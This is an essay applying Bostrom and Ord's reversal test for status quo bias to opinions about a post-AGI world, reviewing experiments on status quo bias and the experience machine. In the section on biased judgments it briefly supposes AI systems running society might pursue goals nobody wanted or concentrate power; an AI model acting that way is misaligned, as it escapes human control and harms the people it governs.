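# The reversal test and status quo bias in judgments about life after AGI

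## Status quo bias and the changes that advanced AI might bring

The reversal test is a way to check whether an objection to a change comes from a preference for things as they are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed it in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article about the ethics of making people more intelligent. Clarke notes in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that many philosophers have since used the test to accuse their opponents of bias, but he thinks it is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord supposed.

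Suppose a woman thinks it would be bad if advanced artificial intelligence made humans smarter, eliminated all jobs, or ran the government. She also thinks it would be bad if humans became less intelligent, if people had to do more drudgery, or if someone removed every automated decision from public life, so on each subject she prefers something close to the status quo.

She may be right, but three such results in a row would be quite a coincidence. Nobody set average human intelligence at its current level with human welfare in mind. Working hours developed through a long history of bargaining, law and habit, and the share of decisions that people leave to software has changed within her lifetime. She may rate the present highly because it is the present, or she may have been thinking of something else when she answered, such as the upheaval of the transition.

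Status quo bias matters in judging the changes advanced AI might bring because nobody can settle these questions by calculation. Bostrom and Ord point out that the long-run effects of a change like cognitive enhancement are impossible to know, and that even a person who knew them all might struggle to say whether they were good on balance. Such judgments therefore rest partly on intuition. If a strong bias distorts that intuition, removing the bias can sometimes improve the judgment more than collecting many more facts.

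### What counts as status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference for an option because it preserves the status quo". In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the status quo as doing nothing or sticking with one's current or previous decision.

Much hangs on the word "because". Plenty of people prefer the present for good reasons, and Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, offers a way to tell them apart from the biased: ask whether the preference would survive the news that the preferred state is not the current one. Suppose the woman defends a working week of about forty hours. If she would have defended twenty hours just as firmly in a country where everyone worked twenty, her preference follows the status quo around. If she would have argued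 for forty there too, she has some other reason, good or bad. (Nebel leaves irrationality out of his definition, since he argues that the bias can sometimes be rational.)

We can seldom tell from a choice alone why people made it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that had to move to make way for a strip mine. The government offered to pay to rebuild it in a similar valley nearby, and its specialists suggested scores of plans. The townspeople picked one extraordinarily like the old town's winding layout, which had developed over centuries without conscious design. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute this to status quo bias, and they may well be right. But the townspeople could also have had reasons to prefer winding streets, seen nothing in the other plans worth giving up the familiar layout for, or loved the old town.

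Inertia is staying with what you have because you lack a motive to change, and it doesn't require believing that the present is better. Gal (2006), in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, asked 110 undergraduates to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or in Philadelphia, and then asked whether they would swap it for one from the other city if swapping took almost no time or effort. Over 85% kept their coin, presumably because they had no motive to swap rather than because they thought it was better. Gal thinks inertia explains most of what other researchers attribute to loss aversion. But it doesn't explain judgments about the future of work or government well, because the woman is judging one state of the world to be worse than another, not just failing to act.

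People may also prefer the status quo because they like what they are used to. In a well-known experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to trade when they had the chance. Perhaps they had grown fond of their gift, which would not be an error. Bostrom and Ord accept this reading of the mug case but don't let it excuse ethical judgments, because judging whether a change would be good for the world is a different task from reporting one's own likings. People's distress at a change does count among its consequences, but it needs to be estimated honestly, and status quo bias can inflate the estimate.

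### Parameters, local optima and the test

The reversal test requires a parameter, a quantity that a proposal would raise or lower. Examples include average cognitive ability, hours worked, and the share of decisions left to AI. The share of decisions is the crudest of these measures, because a simple count of decisions gives the timing of a traffic light the same weight as a declaration of war.

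A local optimum is a value of a parameter from which a small change in either direction makes things worse, though it may not be the best value overall. Local optima are rare, because from most values a small change in one direction would make things better. Someone who says that a bit more of something would be bad and a bit less would also be bad is claiming that the current amount is a local optimum.

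The reversal test applies when a person thinks that raising a parameter would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad. That person must explain why the parameter should stay where it is. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The Alignment Forum's *reversal test* entry uses the human lifespan as its example. Some people say that longer lives would be undesirable because overpopulation would be hard to manage. Under the test, they should either welcome shorter lives or have strong reasons to think that the current lifespan is about right. Rejecting both longer and shorter lives doesn't prove status quo bias, since such reasons may exist.

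Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for very big changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. That weakens the case against the woman on two of her three subjects, since a world with no jobs and a world with no automated decisions are both extremes. Rejecting both government by AI and the removal of every automated decision implies only that the best share of automated decisions lies somewhere in between, which could be far from today's share. For a double rejection to mean much, the proposed changes would have to be smaller, such as five hours more or less in the working week, or a modest shift in which decisions officials leave to software. The test is a stronger challenge to her view on intelligence, as long as the enhancement in question is moderate.

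### AGI and the three changes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that humans can, and a post-AGI world is one in which such AI is widely used. The exact threshold is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Caporal quotes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, defined it in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there by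 that standard.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

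The reversal test doesn't depend on which predicted date is right, because it concerns judgments about what life would be like once such systems are everywhere. The choice of definition does matter for judgments about work. A system that meets OpenAI's definition would come close to making human labour unnecessary, but one that meets Mollick's would not. Mollick acknowledges that his definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

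Bostrom and Ord wrote about cognitive enhancement, which means raising human mental capacities such as memory, abstract reasoning or verbal fluency. They assume a medically safe and affordable method and use genetic engineering as their example, although their argument does not depend on which technology is used. Advanced AI might help bring about such enhancement by speeding up the biological research.

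The end of human labour is a state in which machines do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, so that hours of necessary work fall towards zero. It requires more than AGI in the sense of cognitive work, because someone or something still has to lay the bricks. (*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) counts the neglect of physical tasks against one common definition of AGI.)

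AI stewardship is an arrangement in which AI systems make most of the important collective decisions on humanity's behalf. Some prominent people in the industry oppose it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Business Today reported in *'Superintelligence is...'*. He finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control alongside systems a thousand times smarter than they are. His argument addresses only the consequences of giving AI a larger role. Diagnosing status quo bias would also require knowing what he thinks about giving AI a smaller role than it has today, and why.

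### Destination, journey and attempt

When people call one of these changes bad, they may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether the new state of affairs, once established, would be better or worse than the present one. The second is whether it would be worth the burdens of the transition. The third is whether to attempt the change now, later or never, given that the attempt might fail.

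People can answer "bad" to a survey question such as "Would a world without jobs be good or bad?" for different reasons. A man with a mortgage who pictures losing his wages next spring will probably say "bad" because he is thinking of the transition. His neighbour says "bad" because she doesn't trust the present AI companies to achieve such a world. A third respondent says "bad" because he thinks people would find life without work empty even after a century of adjusting to it. Only the third respondent is judging a world without jobs itself, but the survey records the same answer for all three.

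An example with invented numbers shows how someone can favor the destination and think it worth the journey, yet oppose an attempt to reach it now. Suppose the destination would be 10 units better than the present and the journey there would do 4 units of harm, so that a successful change is worth 6. Suppose also that an attempt today has a 60% chance of success, and that failure would leave the world 12 units worse off than now. The expected value of trying is then 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 12 = −1.2, so a person who believes these numbers should oppose the attempt. If further research raised the chance of success to 80%, the expected value would become 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 12 = +2.4, and she should support an attempt (unless waiting longer would be better still), even though her view of the destination hasn't changed.

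OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to the Hindustan Times report *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. A person can support such a cap and still expect a post-AGI world to be wonderful.

In the reversal test, a double rejection is therefore most suspicious when it is about destinations, because only then does it imply that the parameter already has its best nearby value. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but switching might cost more than it is worth. An American who opposes the switch, and who would equally oppose moving to some third system, is objecting to the expense of switching, not claiming that inches and pounds are the best units available.

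### Biased judgments can be true

Suppose the woman opposes AI stewardship only because it is not how things are done now. AI stewardship could still be a disaster. The systems might pursue goals that nobody wanted, or concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs them, and her judgment would then be true even though she had no good grounds for it. Nebel makes a similar point about preferences: a preference for something good can still be irrational if it has no close connection with what makes that thing good. Diagnosing her bias removes the evidential value of her opinion, but it doesn't change the arguments for and against AI stewardship.

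Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, would go further in her defence, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value even when people can't give reasons for them. That seems plausible for choices like those our ancestors faced, but much less so for AI stewardship, which none of them could have tried.

Some objections also fall outside what the reversal test was designed to assess. Bostrom and Ord consider only judgments about consequences, and they leave open that there may be moral limits on what anyone may do, however good the results. Someone might hold that no government may hand its powers to AI systems without the consent of the governed, even if the systems would govern better. That objection doesn't assume that the present share of decisions made by AI is the best one, so asking whether a smaller share would be better doesn't challenge it.

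However, many objections that sound like matters of right are partly about amounts, and the reversal test is of some use in examining them. Bostrom and Ord discuss the complaint that genetic selection would give parents too much control over their children. If more control would be bad, would it be good for parents to have less than they have now? Bostrom and Ord note that the philosopher Michael Sandel, a critic of enhancement, seems to answer yes, in which case his view may pass the test. The same question applies to the complaint that AI would have too much say over people's lives. A critic who would like AI to have less say than it has today is not rejecting change in both directions, but one who thinks today's amount happens to be right is making a claim about quantity and needs to give a reason for it.

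## Experiments on the preference for what already exists

The more often people prefer an arrangement just because it already exists, the more suspicious we should be of a double rejection. To measure this preference, researchers offer the same options to different groups and change only which option is the current one. If people chose purely on the merits, similar groups should make similar choices.

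### Portfolios, water and office rents

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In one, the students had an inheritance from a great-uncle to invest in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some read that the inheritance was a sum of money. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, and that the taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant. Of the students who inherited money, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those who inherited the bonds and 21% of those who inherited one of the other investments. Each of the other three investments was also most popular when it was the current one, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

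This design removes two good reasons for keeping the portfolio. Switching cost almost nothing, and the students had not chosen the portfolio themselves, so they had no earlier decision to stand by. It does not remove a third reason, which is that a student might suppose the great-uncle had invested wisely.

Another of the problems is closer to the reversal test, because the answer was a quantity. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide scarce water between a town and the local farmers. They all read the same facts about demand, but a third of them read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, a third read 200,000, and a third read 300,000. Their average allocations to the town were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000. Raising the precedent by 200,000 therefore raised the average allocation by only about 50,000, so the students were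 clearly considering other things as well.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked students to value the same office move in both directions. The students imagined running a consulting firm, with the new landlord covering all moving costs. Those whose firm was in an old building said how much extra rent they would pay for a newer, better-placed one. Those already in the newer building said how big a rent cut they would need to move to the old one. The two answers should match, since both value the same difference between the buildings. On a comparable base, students in the old building valued it at about 10% of the rent, and those in the newer building at about 22%.

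In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues in Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong repeated four of the problems with American online workers, 311 in a first round and 316 a year later. They registered their hypotheses in advance and required participants to identify the current option correctly before answering. They also calculated that the original experiment was too small, with only a 57% chance on average of detecting effects of the size it reported.

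Three of the four results replicated. The clearest concerned a road-safety budget, where the odds of choosing any given split were at least 2.4 times as high when it was the current split as when it was an alternative. The effect also appeared in a choice between college jobs and, more weakly, in the investment problem, where two of the four portfolios showed no significant difference. It mostly disappeared when people chose the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest this was because changing the colour cost nothing and carried no risk, and because most people already know which colours they like. They couldn't test these explanations, but they advise caution about calling the bias pervasive.

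Judgments about life after AGI look more like the budget problem than the car problem. They are impersonal, their outcomes are uncertain, and few people have settled views about them. Sticking with the present is also most often sensible when outcomes are uncertain, so the conditions that seem to strengthen the bias also make it harder to distinguish from prudence.

### Mugs, electricity and the right to sue

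People might show habits in imaginary decisions that they drop when something real is at stake. In the mug and chocolate exchange, students received real goods at random, so about half should have wanted to swap. So few did that the rest can't all have preferred their gift from the start, though they may have grown fond of it.

Bostrom and Ord put more weight on a survey of California electricity customers by the economists Hartman, Doane and Woo, because few people grow fond of a power supply. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of which was the customer's current service. The two groups answered as follows:

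| Customers' own service | Chose their own service | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| High reliability | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Low reliability | 58.3% | 5.8% |

However, these customers were not randomly assigned to their service. A household used to power cuts may have bought a generator, and one with steady power may have filled a large freezer, so each would have some reason to prefer the service it had. But such adaptations would have to be very common to explain so lopsided a split in both groups.

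Xiao and colleagues describe a comparison of car insurance in two neighbouring states that bears more directly on questions about institutions. Pennsylvania drivers started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium; 75% kept the full right. New Jersey drivers started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, but only 20% did. Drivers in the two states presumably don't differ that much in how they value the right to sue. Some may never have got round to changing their policy, which would be inertia rather than a judgment about which rule is better.

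### Why people might favour what exists

The usual explanation for this preference is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Bostrom and Ord illustrate it with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and 78% took the gamble. Both groups had the same options, but the wording changed the starting point from which people counted gains and losses.

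Loss aversion alone can lead a person to reject both a change and its reversal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that moving from arrangement A to arrangement B gains 8 units of one good thing and loses 5 units of another, so B is better by 3. Someone who lives under A and counts losses double scores the move at 8 − 10 = −2 and rejects it. If she lived under B, she would score the move to A at 5 − 16 = −11 and reject that too. She would keep whichever arrangement she had, and in each case she could point to a real loss.

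Omission bias is the preference for a harm that results from doing nothing over a smaller harm that results from acting. People also often regret a bad result more when they caused it than when they merely allowed it, so they avoid acting. Both tendencies could make someone too reluctant to attempt a change such as AI stewardship. Like inertia, they explain less about why that person would call AI stewardship bad as a settled state of affairs.

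The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall have proposed causes of status quo bias that apply to settled states. People tend to assume, often without thinking, that things are good because they exist, and better the longer they have existed. Xiao and colleagues distinguish both tendencies from the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like what they have often encountered. For example, someone could think well of a constitution because it is old without ever having read it.

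Age can be evidence of quality, since bad arrangements sometimes get replaced. But if people give age too much weight, their judgments should be most distorted about the oldest features of the present. Average human intelligence is far older than the forty-hour week, which is older than almost any automated decision in government, so this bias would distort judgments about enhancement more than judgments about AI stewardship.

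These explanations can all be true at once. Gal would attribute much of the evidence to inertia instead of loss aversion. The experiments above don't show how much each cause contributes.

### The experience machine

None of those studies asked people to judge a radically different life. The best evidence on how people judge one comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974. He described a machine that could give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or being loved, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you wouldn't remember plugging in, and everything would seem real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life.

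Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that philosophers long treated this refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If people turn down a more pleasant life in the machine, they seem to care about something besides pleasure, such as contact with reality. Most participants in later studies did refuse. Weijers (2014) gave the 1974 version to 79 students, and 84% refused. In a study by Hindriks and Douven (2018), 71% refused a shorter version.

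But everyone who answers the question believes that she already lives in reality, so a refusal could express a preference for reality or for the life she has. In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested separating the two by reversing the starting point. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried this in a paper published in 2010. His participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, they imagined a stranger turning up one Saturday morning to explain that there had been a mistake and their whole life so far had been the product of an experience machine. They were asked whether they wanted to be unplugged.

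De Brigard used three versions. Some participants learned nothing about their real life, and 54% chose to return to it. Others learned that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and only 13% chose to return. A third group learned that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half chose to return.

The prison version provides little evidence about status quo bias, because almost anyone would prefer an ordinary life to prison, whichever they already had. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 13% as the result of the reversed question in general, which greatly exaggerates the reversal.) The Monaco version is more informative because it offered participants both reality and great wealth, and half still turned them down.

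De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. This slightly overstates his results. If people cared only about keeping their present life, most should have stayed in the machine when they knew nothing about the alternative, but 54% left. The results better fit a mixture in which some people want reality, some want the life they know, and many want both but had to choose. Each version also had only 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the 54% was 13 people, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

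### Taking the status quo out of the question

De Brigard's reversal is also limited because it moves the status quo to the other side instead of removing it. If the original question biases people towards reality, the reversed one biases them towards the machine. Comparing the answers can reveal a bias, but neither question gives an unbiased answer.

Weijers tried to write a version of Nozick's experience machine question that avoids status quo bias. Rowland (2017) reprints it in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*. A stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. He had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants say which would be best for him. Because Boris has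 spent equal time in each, neither is his status quo. Of 82 participants, about 55% chose the machine, compared with the 16% who had accepted Nozick's original offer.

Status quo bias accounts for only part of that roughly 40-point difference. Weijers reached the Boris question through intermediate versions, and his later slides give the change at each step. Removing irrelevant features from Nozick's story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a life split evenly between the machine and reality added the last 12. The final step best isolates the status quo effect. The step before it may include some of the same effect, because people are less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. The status quo therefore plausibly accounts for 12 to 24 of the 40 points.

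Weijers concluded that answers to the Boris question are not strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to well-being. Rowland disagreed, arguing that because Boris's life in the machine would be far more enjoyable, a participant could value reality a good deal and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and put it to 81 online participants. Seventy-three chose reality and eight chose the machine. Seven of those eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

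The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a serious mistake undermines this result, because Rowland didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their answer, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A subtler problem is that when the two lives are equally happy, choosing reality sacrifices no happiness, so even someone who is nearly sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. Rowland's result therefore supports the claim that most people give reality some weight in its own right, but it doesn't measure how much.

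In the Boris studies, nearly everyone preferred reality when the status quo was removed and happiness was equal, but only a little under half did when the machine was much more enjoyable. These results suggest that the 84% who refused Nozick's offer were probably influenced by a genuine, moderately strong preference for reality, along with attachment to the present and some misunderstanding of the question.

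### Lost friends and ignored instructions

Some of what looks like status quo bias may be attachment to particular people. Participants who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they have ever known, and they may think the same would happen if they entered Nozick's. Basil Smith raised this objection in 2011, and Weijers tested it. He offered 140 online participants a permanent place in a machine that served only one person, and 42% thought they should accept. Another 101 participants got the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Of this group, 68% thought they should accept.

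Everyone in both groups started from ordinary life, so the 26-point difference comes from changing what that life still contained, not from changing which option was the current one. Weijers suggests that most or even all of the apparent status quo effect in this literature may come from wanting to keep relationships. That would be a much more respectable motive than liking the present as such. It matters for AI futures because a person who imagines a world without jobs may be thinking of the colleagues she would no longer see.

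People also ignore the terms of the question. In Weijers's test of the original story, about a third of those who refused the machine were relying on something the story had ruled out, such as the chance that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better than laypeople in Guido Löhr's 2018 comparison, where errors of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. If a survey asks people to assume that an AI government works perfectly, many of them will probably still worry that it won't.

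When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. People may have been recoiling from the tanks and electrodes, but the pill also changes what they are giving up, since a person who takes it still perceives the real world and merely feels better about it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still holds that psychological factors, including risk aversion and status quo bias, help explain the refusals. If risk aversion explains much of the effect, some people may have refused out of ordinary prudence.

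### From group averages to one person's opinion

Samuelson and Zeckhauser's pooled results give a rough idea of how many supporters an option gains by being the status quo. They calculated that an option with 50% support in a neutral two-way choice would get 59% as the status quo. If being the status quo only ever draws people towards an option, 50 of every 59 supporters would have chosen it anyway, and the other 15% or so chose it because it was the status quo. With four equally popular options, support for the current one rises from 25% to 38.5%, and about 35% of its supporters chose it for that reason. For an option that only 9% would choose in a neutral contest among four, support rises to 25.4%, and nearly two-thirds of its supporters chose it because it was the status quo.

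These figures come from students making imaginary choices about investments, jobs and car colours. None of the experiments in this section asked about AI, so the figures don't apply directly to opinions about it. A more direct experiment would describe the same AI arrangement to all participants but tell only half of them that it was already in place. Still, the arithmetic shows why even a common bias can't safely be assumed in a particular case. The woman who dislikes all three changes may be one of the 9 or one of the 50. The evidence makes the first likely enough to be worth checking, but that requires looking at her own reasons.

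## How the reversal test works, with cognitive enhancement as the example

Consider the woman's opinion that it would be bad if advanced AI made humans smarter. To check it for status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord would put an odd-sounding question to her: if there were a safe way to lower human intelligence, would using it be good on balance? They expect the great majority of people who object to higher intelligence to object to lower intelligence as well. If she does too, the argument against her runs as follows:

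1. She judges that raising average intelligence would make things worse overall.
2. She judges that lowering it by the same amount would also make things worse overall.
3. If both judgments are right, the present level is a local optimum, at least for changes of that size.
4. Few of the levels that intelligence could have are local optima, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one.
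5. She therefore owes a reason for thinking that it is one, or some other reason for leaving it alone.
6. If she can't give a good reason, we should suspect that status quo bias influenced her original judgment.

The test only gives reason to suspect status quo bias, and Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often answer the challenge. They assume a safe method, so an opponent of enhancement can't answer by pointing to side effects. She also can't just say that she wouldn't want the treatment herself, since the argument is about the consequences for everyone.

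The reversed question is most useful when applied to a particular objection. Some critics fear that smarter people would invent more destructive weapons. If so, less intelligent people would presumably invent fewer of them, which counts in favour of lowering intelligence. Suppose a critic replies that lower intelligence would still be bad, because it would also mean fewer cures and worse government. She then thinks that losing those benefits would outweigh having fewer such weapons, so she needs to explain why gaining more cures and better government wouldn't outweigh the danger of more destructive weapons.

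Other critics think that greater intelligence would do no good if everyone had it. Bostrom and Ord quote Søren Holm, who asks what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. They also quote Kean Birch, who argues that if all parents selected for intelligence, no child would gain an advantage over the others. But if only rank mattered, lowering everyone's intelligence equally would do no harm either, since nobody would lose their place. Few people would accept that. A population that was worse at arithmetic would make more mistakes with medicines, however evenly the decline fell. (Strictly, someone who thinks that a change in either direction would make no difference hasn't doubly rejected anything. She needs a further claim, such as that the change would be expensive, before she can call it bad.)

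### How unusual is a local optimum?

Bostrom and Ord draw a curve with average intelligence on the horizontal axis and the goodness of the consequences on the vertical axis. They point out that only the tops of its hills are local optima, so someone who rejects a small step in both directions is claiming that average intelligence is now at or very near the top of a hill.

A large step differs from a small one because it can go far past the best level. Suppose, for illustration, that intelligence can take any of eleven levels, from 0 to 10, and the present level is 5. One level is best, and the further a level is from it in either direction, the worse things are. We have no idea which level is best, so we treat each as equally likely. Moving one step, to 4 or 6, makes things worse in both directions only if 5 is best. Moving five steps, to 0 or 10, makes things worse in both directions if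 the best level is anything from 3 to 7. If it is 7, for example, then 5 is two steps away from the best level, while 10 is three steps away and 0 is seven.

| Size of the change | Best levels that make both directions worse | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| 3 steps | 4, 5, 6 | 3 in 11 (27%) |
| 5 steps | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 in 11 (45%) |

This is the reason for Bostrom and Ord's concession, in their footnote 23, about very large changes.

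The same thing happens on a smooth curve. Near a peak, changing the parameter by an amount *d* changes the value by roughly *sd* − ½*cd*², where *s* is the slope at the present level and *c* measures how sharply the curve bends downwards. A change of size *d* lowers the value in either direction only if the slope, ignoring its sign, is less than ½*cd*. The curve must be almost level to meet this condition when *d* is tiny, but steeper slopes meet it as *d* grows.

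The limit matters most for post-AGI worlds, because people tend to imagine them as extremes. The woman can be right to reject both a humanity with minds far beyond any living person's and a humanity that can barely read, and still be wrong to want no change from today's level of intelligence. In four of the five cases where both five-step moves are worse, the best level is not 5, and a single step in the right direction would be an improvement.

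The assumption that every level is equally likely to be best is crude, and in many ordinary cases it is false. A man who keeps his thermostat at 20 degrees and would dislike both 18 and 22 is probably not biased, because he chose that setting by adjusting the dial until he was comfortable. A local optimum is less surprising when something has been pushing the parameter towards one. Nobody has adjusted average human intelligence in this way, though natural selection might have done something similar.

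### How much suspicion is fair?

A double rejection is good evidence of bias only if unbiased people would rarely give the same two answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before asking anything we think there is a 50% chance that status quo bias shaped a person's opinion of enhancement, and that 90% of biased people would reject both changes, compared with 10% of unbiased people. Of 200 people, 100 are biased, and 90 of them reject both changes. The other 100 are unbiased, and 10 of them reject both. So 90 of the 100 people who reject both changes are biased, and a person who rejects both has a 90% chance of being biased.

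Now suppose that good reasons for rejecting both changes are common, so that 60% of unbiased people reject both. Then 150 people reject both changes, 90 of them biased and 60 unbiased. The chance that any one of these people is biased is 60%, not much more than the 50% we started with.

The result also depends on the share of people we assume are biased before the test. If we had started at 20%, a double rejection would raise the probability that someone is biased to 69% where unbiased people rarely doubly reject, but only to 27% where they often do. Anyone who claims the test has exposed an opponent's bias is relying on estimates of both the starting share and how often unbiased people doubly reject, usually without giving either.

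Rejecting small changes in both directions is stronger evidence of bias than rejecting large ones. In the eleven-level example, people who always judged correctly would reject both one-step moves 9% of the time and both five-step moves 45% of the time. If we start from a 50% chance of bias and still assume that biased people reject both moves 90% of the time, rejecting both one-step moves raises the chance of bias to 91%, while rejecting both five-step moves raises it to 66%.

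Asking for reasons provides a second piece of evidence. Go back to the 150 people who doubly reject when good reasons are common, and suppose that 80% of the unbiased ones can explain themselves well, but only 30% of the biased ones can. Of the 75 people who can't give a good explanation, 63 are biased, or 84%. Of the 75 who can, 27 are biased, or 36%. A good answer lowers the suspicion without removing it, because people can think of a good reason after they have made up their minds. (The reason may still be good, of course, and then it deserves attention whoever gives it.)

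Bostrom and Ord go further and infer that if someone's considered judgment changes after she applies the test, status quo bias had affected her earlier judgment, since the test is meant to remove that bias. This inference is too strong, because she might have changed her mind after the reversed question led her to notice something she had overlooked, such as how much of ordinary life depends on other people's competence. An oversight isn't the same as a preference for the status quo, though her new judgment is probably better informed in either case.

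### Enhancement that AI develops or delivers

Suppose AI systems discovered a gene therapy that safely improved memory. The parameter, intelligence, would be the same as in Bostrom and Ord's example, and so would the argument. Someone who accepted the therapy from a human biologist but not from an AI would be objecting to its source rather than to greater intelligence.

An AI assistant or a brain implant is harder to fit into the argument, because it changes both what a person can do with it and what she can do without it, and these can move in opposite directions. A student who has an AI system write all her essays might hand in better essays while becoming a worse writer. Anyone who applies the reversal test to "intelligence" here needs to decide which ability they mean.

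If the woman fears that AI would make people worse at thinking for themselves, she is objecting to a decrease in that ability. She would presumably welcome an AI tutor that made them better at it, so she has not rejected both an increase and a decrease. If she thinks instead that people with AI assistants would be able to do too much, it makes sense to ask whether they can already do too much with search engines and calculators, and whether they should be able to do less.

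Public worry about AI and thinking seems to be mostly about decline. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports a survey in which majorities of Americans took a negative view of AI's effect on people's ability to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships. Opinions about its effect on solving problems and making difficult decisions were more balanced but still leaned negative. These respondents doubt that AI will improve human minds, but we can't tell from their answers whether they would object if it did.

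### What surveys have asked about enhancement

Public opinion of enhancement in general is fairly favourable. For *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), Eurobarometer surveyed 34,207 people in the European Union and eight other countries in September and October 2024. Among EU citizens, 73% thought that new technologies for brain and cognitive enhancement would have a positive effect on our way of life in the next 20 years, ranging from 51% in Romania to 88% in Spain. Only 55% of them expected a positive effect from artificial intelligence.

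Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025, using quotas to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and region. Each person read about one technology with randomly varied features. It might reduce skin ageing, strengthen resistance to infections, or improve memory and concentration. It might be an implant or a form of gene editing, with mild or severe side effects. About 53% said they would adopt the technology they read about. Demand was highest for the health technologies, followed by those for memory and concentration, and then the cosmetic ones.

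The researchers also varied the technology's purpose. Some participants read that it would bring people back to typical levels, and others that it would take them beyond those levels. The second description lowered adoption by about five percentage points, roughly as much as severe side effects did. This fits the idea that people are biased towards the status quo and treat normal ability as a reference point, but it fits equally well with the ordinary moral view that helping someone with an impairment matters more than helping someone who is already doing fine.

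Neither survey included a question about lowering ability. The Europeans rated the effects of new enhancement technologies, and each American judged a single proposed improvement. So we don't know how many people would reject both an increase and a decrease in ability, but the number can't be larger than the number who reject an increase, which we can estimate roughly. Before reading about a particular technology, half of the American sample said how they expected enhancement to affect people's well-being. Of these, about 42% expected mainly positive consequences, 22% expected negative ones, and the rest were undecided. Unless many of the undecided later opposed enhancement, Bostrom and Ord's argument would apply to perhaps a fifth of Americans at most.

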